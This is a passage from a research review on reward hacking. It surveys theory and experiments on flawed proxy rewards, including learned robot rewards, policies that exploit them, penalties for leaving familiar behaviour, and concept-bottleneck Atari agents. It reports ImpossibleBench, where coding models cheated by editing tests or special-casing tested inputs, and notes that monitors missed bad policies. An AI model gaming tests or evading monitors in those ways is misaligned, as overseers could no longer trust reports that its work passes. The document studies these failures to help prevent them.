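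Laidlaw and colleagues also consider unhackability too restrictive to be useful. Designers choose proxies that work under ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive as they usually do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and they count it as hacking when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. They prove that maximising the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty can be. The penalty in their theorem measures changes in how often the policy visits each state and action, whereas the usual KL penalty on language models measures changes in action probabilities.

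This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Policies near the base still include pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, but training can still end with higher true reward than it started with. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training would probably never find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

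Designers can also restrict the system by supplying a model of how the environment responds to actions, such as a physics simulator. Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved a parallel result for these models. On any set of policies with volume, an imperfect model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all equally. For finite sets, there is no matching guarantee that a safe alternative exists.

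They do give a planning horizon within which any reversal stays small. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most 0.01 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions. Up to an effective horizon of 11 steps, the model cannot rate one policy more than 1 point above another that is actually more than 1 point better. At 100 steps, the same error allows reversals of nearly 50 points out of a possible 100. An expert's simulator that is almost right may therefore be safe for short tasks and badly exploitable over long ones.

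### What happens to the omitted attributes

Unhackability concerns whether the proxy can rise while the true objective falls. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines where optimisation leads when the proxy covers only some of the attributes people value and all of them compete for limited resources. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there, because otherwise the optimiser could shift resources from that attribute to one the proxy includes.

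They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is harder still. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. True utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the others are at 0. The designer chose two attributes that matter, but optimising them helped only until the losses in the other two outweighed the gains.

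The loss is not always serious, because an omitted attribute may be tolerable even at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if that minimum is low enough and gains in some attributes cannot keep making up for losses in others.

Extra reward terms can also do harm. Experts often reward steps towards a goal, like the targets in the boat race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment in which the agent earns a large reward M for reaching the final goal, but must then wait a very long time before it can earn more. If the proxy also rewards the agent with as little as M/20 for being in a useful intermediate state, the agent maximises its average proxy reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

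### Larger sets of policies and nearer errors

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) examines how far tighter restrictions on policies improve safety. If every policy in class 𝒜 also belongs to class ℬ, then the highest proxy score and the largest proxy gap in ℬ are each at least as large as in 𝒜. Removing policies can therefore never increase the largest available gap.

This ordering compares what classes contain, so it doesn't predict what a search will find. A search may quickly find an exploit in a small, well-organised class but miss the same exploit in a larger one. The ordering also doesn't apply to classes that only partly overlap, and comparing those by how far each lets the policy move from its starting point may be misleading.

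Wahi uses an example with three possible outputs to show that distance from the starting policy is not a reliable guide to how far the proxy can overstate a policy's true value. The starting policy gives each output a probability of 1/3. All three outputs are worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One class of policies contains the starting policy and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which is at a KL divergence of 0.280 from it. The other contains the starting policy and (0.333, 0.4, 0.267), at a divergence of only 0.013. The largest gap between expected proxy score and true value is 1/3 in the first class but 0.4 in the second, because only the second class contains a policy that makes the wrongly scored output more likely than the starting policy does.

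Distance from the starting policy does limit how much the expected gap can change. If the proxy's errors span a range M, the limit at KL divergence d is M√(d/2). For the short move, the limit is 0.08 and the actual change is 0.07. The limit can rule out large harm near the starting policy, but it cannot show which of two restrictions is more vulnerable.

In a further calculation with five outputs, Wahi compared best-of-n sampling with a restricted class of policies that could shift probability only along one fixed scale and up to a limit. True reward started at 0.31. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, best-of-n sampling eventually drove true reward towards 0.10, while the restricted class ended at 0.60. With a different proxy, which overrated a worthless output that the starting policy already produced half the time, the restricted class ended at 0.04. The same restriction therefore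 helped only when it prevented the policy from exploiting the proxy's error.

### What chosen features cannot express

If a reward depends only on chosen features, two outputs with the same features must receive the same score. For example, if the features are length, format and number of citations, a true answer and a false one can score equally. A policy can then sacrifice truth to raise its score, for example by inventing citations, which is easier than finding real ones.

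With more features, the reward could differ between these answers, but it would not always fit people's preferences better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains why by splitting a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Excess loss is how much worse the model predicts people's choices than someone who knew the exact probability of every choice. The embedding loss comes from distinctions that the features cannot express, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can express.

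Their example has three responses, described by two yes-or-no features as y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Across all annotators, y₁ is preferred to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, each two-thirds of the time. Pooling votes from people with different but consistent tastes can produce such a cycle. In the standard model of preferences, odds of two to one correspond to a score difference of log 2. The three differences around the cycle would then have to add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

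With only the first feature, the model cannot tell y₁ from y₃, and the best reward predicts an even chance for every pair. The resulting error is about 0.057 per comparison (in natural-log units), all of it embedding loss. With both features, the model can tell all three responses apart, but the best single score still predicts an even chance for every pair. Adding the second feature therefore leaves the error at about 0.057 but changes all of it from embedding loss to agreement cost.

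In general, adding features never increases the error behind the embedding loss and never reduces a lower bound on the agreement cost. Cycles in people's preferences set a floor that no choice of features can remove. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of dimensions, both on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. This gives some support to short feature lists, but it concerns how well a reward fits pooled preferences, not how well the reward holds up when a policy optimises against it. A short list also hides disagreements between people without settling them.

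Even features that can express every judgement correctly do not guarantee a sound reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, learned from the comparisons of voters whose own preferences are also weighted sums. It shows that the standard training method breaks basic rules of fair voting, including Pareto optimality, which requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A response can then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward, because training minimises the average error over all comparisons and may get one pair wrong to fit the others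 better. The same paper finds that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two.

### Why more data does not repair wrong structure

A learner makes some errors because it has seen too little, and these shrink as data accumulate. Errors that come from the wrong form do not. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives a bound that separates the two for a learner that estimates long-run reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its total regret after K episodes is at most

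- √K + Kε

where ε measures how far the best weighted sum falls short of the truth. Divided by K, this becomes 1/√K + ε per episode. Four times as much experience halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The second term is unavoidable in general, since even a learner with perfect information would have to choose among the same weighted sums.

The three-policy example works the same way. A million more measurements of quality would make the proxy more precise, but B would still rank first. This limitation puts structured models at a disadvantage to flexible ones, which can at least in principle learn about side effects from enough suitable data. It also gives a formal reason for the plateau that Sutton described in systems built on human knowledge.

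Changing the data or the training method can still help. Hollender and Kraiczy restore Pareto optimality by changing which comparisons the dataset contains, but keep the usual training method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) keeps the weighted sum and reduces the number of violations by changing the learning algorithm. Both repairs apply when the features can express the right ranking but training has failed to find it. If the features leave out something that matters, someone has to notice and change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend treating reward design as a continuing process, and show that a designer who keeps updating an incomplete proxy as conditions change can, in theory, keep benefiting from it.

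## Experiments that change what a learned reward can see

In a simulated robot task, researchers can test what happens when an expert changes a learned reward's inputs. The simulator has an exact formula for the true reward. The researchers hide it from the learner, train a policy on the reward the learner produces, and then use the formula to measure how well the policy does. They can also add or remove one input at a time while keeping everything else the same. Outside a simulator nobody has the formula, so an expert has to judge which inputs matter.

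### Accurate rewards and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied three such tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, the experiments started with an expert policy trained on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. The recorded attempts therefore ranged from good to very poor. The true reward determined which of two attempts was better, so the comparisons contained no human error. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 attempts. A small neural network learned a reward from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy on that reward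 for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues checked whether these policies failed because reinforcement learning had not found the behaviour that the learned reward scored highest. They used the learned reward to score each failing policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The failing policy scored higher in all three tasks, so the optimisation had worked and the fault lay in the learned reward. In Reacher, for example, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

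Adding comparisons did not reliably improve the policy. In Feeding, increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, the same increase raised the learned reward's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and the policy's success from 4% to 10%, but the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The policy also stayed poor when the researchers gathered comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons that involved the current policy's attempts, then updated the reward and the policy. The reward's test error remained very low throughout.

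Validation accuracy was a poor predictor of behaviour even among learned rewards. When the researchers added noise to the comparisons, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and reached only 98.5%.

### Why the arm spins

The true reward in Reacher falls as the fingertip gets further from the target and as the arm uses more torque. The policy trained on the learned reward folds the arm and spins it very fast instead of reaching for the target.

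The network's inputs included the angular velocity of each joint, which does not affect the true reward. In the training data, higher speeds were correlated with slightly higher rewards, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. The recordings contained no very fast spinning, so this weight did little harm on held-out comparisons. The network also correctly ranked a folded arm below one that had reached the target.

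Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reward subtracts 1 point per unit of distance and adds 0.01 points per unit of speed, and that the fingertip is never more than 1 unit from the target. At speeds of up to 10, speed adds at most 0.1 points and seldom changes which attempt scores higher. At a speed of 1,000, it adds 10 points, while moving closer to the target can gain at most 1. Testing the reward on recorded attempts will not reveal this problem, but a policy will discover it during training.

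Besides its error on speed, the network gave higher scores for a larger gap between fingertip and target along one axis, and for using torque at one of the joints. Both inputs do matter to the true reward, but the network had learned the wrong relationship.

### Removing irrelevant inputs

Since the researchers knew the formula, they could label every input as relevant or irrelevant. In Reacher, the irrelevant inputs were the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing them all left only the torques and the fingertip's position relative to the target, and the policy improved dramatically. When they removed only some of the irrelevant inputs, performance fell almost linearly as the number left in increased. This is good evidence for the hopeful view of structure, because an expert could make the same change knowing only which inputs matter, without knowing the right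 weights.

Pruning did not help in Feeding. A good reward should rise as the spoon approaches the mouth and fall once the spoon has passed it. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so distance to the mouth was hard to distinguish in the data from the signed difference in position, which keeps changing in the same direction after the spoon passes the mouth. The network learned the signed difference, so the policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

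The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a relevant input, so removing irrelevant inputs would not have prevented this error. An expert would have had to specify the form of the reward as well as its inputs, for instance by supplying the absolute distance.

### Adding a concept

In Itch Scratching, the researchers first tried giving the network more data, making it larger, removing the irrelevant inputs and keeping the comparisons free of error, but the robot still did not scratch. A scratch in this task means touching the right spot, at a point far enough from the previous contact, without pressing too hard. The inputs contained all the information needed to identify one, including the tool's previous position and force.

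The researchers then added one yes-or-no input, "scratched", which recorded whether a proper scratch had just happened, and performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network tends to learn correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout an attempt, and so fails to learn a relation that combines many variables and matters only at certain moments. Results from HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, are consistent with this. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs, and the learned reward was roughly right given enough comparisons.

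The "scratched" result shows how much one good concept can help, but it overstates what an expert would contribute. The true reward includes a term for scratching, and the new input used the simulator's exact definition of it, so the network was given part of the answer. An expert working without that definition might forget the limit on force, and the robot could then earn the reward by scratching hard enough to injure the patient's arm.

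### Hiding a relevant input

The researchers also made the opposite change in Feeding, removing the reward network's information about what happened to the food, which mattered to the task. Success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. These runs are separate from the main comparison, in which Feeding succeeded 60% of the time.

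A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted inputs, so the robot could feed someone without observing the food. But without information about the food, the learned reward network put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and it also relied on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that have no bearing on the true reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts this kind of loss, because a policy has no incentive to preserve an attribute that its reward omits.

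An expert who prunes inputs can therefore ruin the result by keeping the wrong one, such as the joint speeds in Reacher, or by removing a necessary one, such as the food in Feeding.

### Changing the size of the reward model

Enlarging the reward network helped it fit the true reward in some cases and gave the policy more errors to exploit in others, because a larger network can represent more rewards. With the largest dataset, the Feeding policy improved steadily as the network grew, while the Reacher policy improved at first and then fell below its result with the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks did worse.

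Tien and colleagues also compared the rewards learned by a larger and a smaller network directly with the true reward, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards are equivalent. The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). However, shrinking a network restricts it in ways that have nothing to do with the task, so it is not equivalent to building in expert knowledge.

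All of this is early evidence, and the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. The standard reward network had two hidden layers (128 and 64 units), the main results average three runs, and a program generated every comparison.

### Telling the learner why

Pruning requires a list of relevant inputs before training starts. More recent work has looked for easier ways to supply the same knowledge.

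One approach is to ask for a reason along with each preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which also differed in colour. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours.

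A reward model trained on picking comparisons alone was right 98% of the time before the swap and 54% after it. Training on both tasks together, which breaks the overall link between size and colour, raised accuracy after the swap only to 60%. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to the comparisons raised it to 82%. This method represents each attempt and each reason as a vector, and splits the attempt's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. Training then makes the first part account for the preference and penalises any difference that comes from the second.

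Reasons also made additional data more useful. With 2,000 comparisons per task, the figure reached 91%, while the other methods tested soon levelled off. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. With four tasks, however, the version that scored 82% did slightly worse at pulling than a model without reasons (86% against 91%).

Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often, but this was an easier test than the one the spinning arm failed, because the policies learned from a fixed set of recordings and had less opportunity to reach strange states. A program also supplied the reasons, which were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

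A language model can also do the expert's job of identifying which inputs matter. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot arm learns from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant. The method then adds random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalises the learned reward for changing in response. If it set those numbers to zero instead, a single mistake by the language model would delete information that the reward needs. With the penalty, the reward can still use a wrongly marked input if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence for it.

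In tests that included a real robot, this method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. A penalty seems wiser than deleting inputs whenever the list of relevant inputs might be wrong, given what happened when the Feeding reward stopped tracking the food.

### Hand-built inputs still need the right data

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) compares expert-designed inputs with learned ones more directly. One of its models receives relations the researchers chose by hand, such as the distance from the robot's gripper to each object and the object's type. Two others, both graph networks, receive the objects' positions and have to learn the relations.

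In one test, the robot should avoid a laptop that has a harmless cup next to it. A person who corrects the robot by pulling its arm away from the laptop also pulls it away from the cup, so the correction does not indicate which object was the problem. No model learned from these corrections to avoid the laptop specifically. The hand-built relations did not help because they described both objects equally well.

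The researchers then replayed the same robot motion and changed only the laptop's position. This time, the model with hand-built relations learned a feature close to the correct one, while the graph networks marked too wide an area as forbidden. The expert's inputs helped only after the researchers had intervened to separate two variables that had always changed together. This agrees with the causal argument that more data of the same kind cannot separate such variables.

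When the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, the graph networks were better than the hand-built model at learning that a closed cup made no difference. They can also represent relations between two objects, such as an open cup beside a laptop, which the hand-built model leaves out. Ngui and colleagues generated the corrections themselves and measured only the error in the learned feature. They did not train a policy on it, so the question raised by the spinning arm, whether the feature would survive optimisation, remains open.

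### Staying close to familiar behaviour

These methods all try to make the learned reward correct, while Laidlaw and colleagues assume it will be wrong somewhere. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The two rewards can still differ without limit in situations that policy never reaches.

In their traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward falls as everyone's journeys take longer, while the proxy is average speed. A policy that maximises the proxy blocks the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramp never arrive. The true reward was about −2,300 under the base policy and −57,400 under the policy that blocks the ramp.

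To prevent this, they maximise

- J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The χ² divergence is the average, over everything the new policy does, of

- (how often the new policy does it) / (how often the base policy does it) − 1

If a policy spends half its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1%, the ratio there is 50 and the penalty is heavy. With this penalty, the true reward in Traffic rose to about −1,150, compared with −930 when training on the true reward.

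The usual penalty on changes in action probabilities did nearly as well in Traffic, at −1,330, but in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the best policies trained with it were no better than the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, yet over time it takes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. In the same simulation, penalising changes in visits removed most of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward.

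Tien and colleagues had tried a related penalty, and it made their policies worse. Both methods estimate the divergence with a second network that learns to tell one policy's behaviour from another's. Tien's team trained that network in advance and kept it fixed, and the policy learned to exploit its errors too. Laidlaw and colleagues keep retraining it as the policy changes. However, they reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and designers usually can't choose the strength that way.

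### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go a step further. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

- max over policies π of the minimum over rewards R of J(π, R)

They call this Max-Min. The inner minimum has an exact solution. First rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Any true reward with correlation r then equals r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nothing more is known about the remainder, so the method assumes whichever one is worst for the policy. The result is

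- worst case = r·P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the policy's average proxy reward after rescaling. The base policy always scores 0.

For a policy with P = 2 and χ² = 13, the last square root is 3. If r = 0.9, the worst case is 1.8 − 1.31 = 0.49, so the policy is certain to improve on the base policy. If r = 0.3, the worst case is 0.6 − 2.86 = −2.26, so the same policy could be much worse than the base policy.

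This method guards against many implausible rewards. For example, a reward could have the required correlation and still attach an enormous penalty to a harmless situation that the base policy almost never reaches. Guarding against all such rewards can make a policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second version, Linear Max-Min, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. An expert specifies the features but not their weights, which can take any non-negative value. The method then considers the worst case only among those possible weights.

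### What the structure gained and lost

They compared the two versions on Traffic and on Pandemic, a simulation in which the policy sets the level of lockdown. In Traffic, the proxy combines speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles, and the true reward replaces speed with journey time. In Pandemic, the proxy covers infections and two aspects of the restrictions, and the true reward adds their political cost. Both versions trained only on the proxy. In the table, a score of 0 matches the base policy and higher is better.

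| Measure | Traffic, Max-Min | Traffic, Linear Max-Min | Pandemic, Max-Min | Pandemic, Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true reward | 12.70 | 16.46 | 1.25 | 3.65 |
| Worst weights on the proxy's features | −0.06 | 0.20 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Worst weights on the true reward's features | −0.06 | −0.12 | −1.11 | −0.17 |
| Worst of all correlated rewards | −268 | −11,900 | −63 | −682,000 |

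Structure helps when the expert's list of features is right. Linear Max-Min is ahead in both tasks, and its worst case is better than the base policy. In the third row, the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list. Linear Max-Min then falls slightly behind in Traffic and stays ahead in Pandemic, though its lead there shrinks from 1.76 to 0.94.

The Pandemic scores before rescaling show where the loss comes from. The Max-Min policy scores −11.01 on both the proxy and the true reward because it incurred no political cost. The Linear Max-Min policy scores −5.93 on the proxy and −9.90 on the true reward, so it lost about 4 points to political cost. Political cost was not on its list of features, and the policy accepted it in exchange for gains on features that were listed. The exchange happened to improve the true score, but it would have lowered it if political cost had carried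 enough weight.

The last row is for rewards that are not assumed to be a weighted sum, and there the structured version is far worse. Its policy visits situations that are rare under the base policy and relies on the features to describe them fully. How much this matters depends on how plausible the strange rewards behind these numbers are. In a less extreme test, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlations, using the true reward's features. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Linear Max-Min was best mainly near the correlation assumed in its training.

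Neither comparison tests whether an expert could have drawn up the list of features. In Traffic and Pandemic, the features came from the simulators' reward formulas. The diabetes simulation would have been a better test, because it offers many measures of a patient's health and no obvious way to combine them. Liu and colleagues left Linear Max-Min out of that simulation, partly because the proxy and the true reward each used a single feature, and partly because choosing a better set would have required medical knowledge.

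Both versions also need a value for r, which a designer would normally have to guess. Liu and colleagues tried nine values and kept the one with the best worst-case performance, which they could identify without the true reward. The value of r made a large difference. In Traffic, where the base policy's true reward is about −1,004 in their version of the task, Max-Min reached −750 with r = 0.3. It did worse than the base policy when r was too low or too high, scoring −1,428 with r = 0.1 and −1,337 with r = 0.9.

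## Experiments that restrict what the agent can do

A designer can leave a flawed reward in place and instead limit how finely the agent can act, what it can see, which concepts it can use, or where it can go. Skalse and colleagues proved that some safe proxy exists for almost any finite set of policies, but a designer who already has a flawed proxy needs to know whether a restriction will stop an agent from exploiting that proxy.

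### More capable agents under a flawed reward

In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made agents more capable rather than restricting them. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations: traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. One measured traffic speed only near an on-ramp.

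The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they varied three other kinds of capability, each in one simulation.

| Capability increased | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All four | Generally rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
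| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Quality of observations (more virus testing) | COVID-19 | No clear change | Fell slightly |

For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. When the reward used average speed instead of journey time, agents with small networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the on-ramp, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later tried to prevent. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average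 level of restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest.

The diabetes case is less convincing. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. At the assumed prices of $1,350 per visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would willingly pay more for the safer treatment, so whether this counts as gaming depends on whose objective is the true one.

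The proxy that failed with longer training, which penalised jerky flying too little, was one of the four that did no harm as networks grew. A proxy can therefore look safe in tests that increase one kind of capability and fail when another kind increases.

Because the drops were sudden, Pan and colleagues also tested monitors that compare an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often a monitor rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. Each of the three monitors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. Training an agent to satisfy such a monitor would also reward any bad behaviour that the monitor failed to detect.

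### Preventing gaming or weakening the agent

An agent that is too weak to find an exploit may also be too weak to do the task, so these results may not be a good reason to prefer weaker agents. For example, removing the boat's engine in CoastRunners would stop it from both circling the lagoon and finishing the race.

In a simulator, researchers could separate a restriction's effect on gaming from its effect on ability by training four agents: one on the proxy and one on the true reward, each with and without the restriction. Suppose that, without the restriction, the agent trained on the true reward gets a true score of 100 and the agent trained on the proxy gets 20. If the restricted agents score 90 and 85, the restriction lowers ability by 10 points and cuts the loss from the flawed proxy from 80 points to 5. If they score 25 and 20, that loss also falls to 5, but only because the restricted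 agent can do little. The researchers should then train the restricted agents harder, since an exploit may appear suddenly.

Pan and colleagues trained their agents only on proxies, so their study lacks half of this comparison. Of their results, the one on action precision comes closest to showing that a restriction prevents gaming. They rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With larger steps, the agent earned about as much proxy reward and more true reward, so the restriction had not simply made it worse at everything.

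One Riverraid proxy gave the opposite result. It rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so limiting network size would have lowered the true reward. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, but a designer could fix the bug without weakening the agent.

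*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how restrictions affect both cheating and honest performance in language models that write code. It alters programming tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests, which means any pass is a cheat, and compares the results with performance on the original tasks. Hiding the tests from the models cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered their performance on the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance and still prevented them from editing the tests. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop other methods, such as writing code that handles the tested cases specially.

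### Agents that decide through named concepts

A model with a concept bottleneck first describes its input in terms people understand, then decides from that description alone. Some researchers build reward models this way, but *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) puts the bottleneck in the policy.

The agents play Atari games. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with each object's type, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation. Prewritten functions then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these relations. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, so that a person can follow each choice as a series of comparisons. In a skiing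 game, for instance, the agent steers right when the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. An expert can delete any object, property, relation or action that seems irrelevant.

The bottleneck agent's decision tree exposed a shortcut in Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between the heights of the ball and that paddle is 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to follow. Researchers had trained agents on Pong for years without noticing the shortcut. For ordinary agents, which learn from pixels, they had drawn importance maps that mark the parts of the screen affecting a decision. These maps looked sensible because they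 highlighted the ball and both paddles.

To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. The researchers then deleted the opponent from the bottleneck's list of objects and trained a new agent.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | Play with the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from pixels | 16.4 | Random level |
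| Bottleneck, opponent included | 17.2 | Random level |
| Bottleneck, opponent deleted | 17.5 | Still able to play |

A human scores 14.6 on the same scale and a random player scores −20.7. The differences between the three agents are smaller than the variation between runs. Deleting the opponent therefore removed the shortcut without measurably reducing ability, and it required the expert to know only that a player should watch the ball.

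However, the reward in Pong was correctly specified. The agent that watched the opponent's paddle was winning, and its shortcut failed only when the game changed. The experiment is good evidence that experts can remove a spurious feature from a policy, but it does not show that doing so prevents specification gaming.

Kangaroo is a better test of specification gaming. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. The bottleneck agent without expert guidance and the agent that learned from pixels both punched monkeys and did not complete the level. The named concepts made this behaviour easy to see, but they did not change what the game rewarded. Delfosse and colleagues corrected the behaviour by changing the reward, not the policy. The bottleneck helped them write an additional reward for moving towards the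 joey, and the guided agent then completed the level every time.

Such repairs can create new exploits. The skiing game gives credit for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of a run, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which actions earned it. The researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they also rewarded speed, its average score was −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for a human.

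Deleting concepts can also make an agent perform worse. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 with expert guidance. The experts had deleted the boxers' previous positions, speed and velocity, which left the agent with little information about movement. This may explain the fall, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested more generally whether such agents had learned the right lesson. They gave agents trained on ordinary Atari games easier versions of those games, such as one where a chicken has to cross a road on which all the cars have stopped. If an agent does worse on an easier version, difficulty can't be the reason. Human volunteers improved on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents that learned from pixels did much worse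 on most of them.

Across a larger set of games and variations, the concept-bottleneck agents had the smallest overall drop in performance of any agents tested, at 20%. Changing the colours hardly affected agents that received a list of objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the world as objects helps but is not enough. An agent can learn a shortcut from named concepts as easily as from pixels, and a person still has to notice the shortcut.

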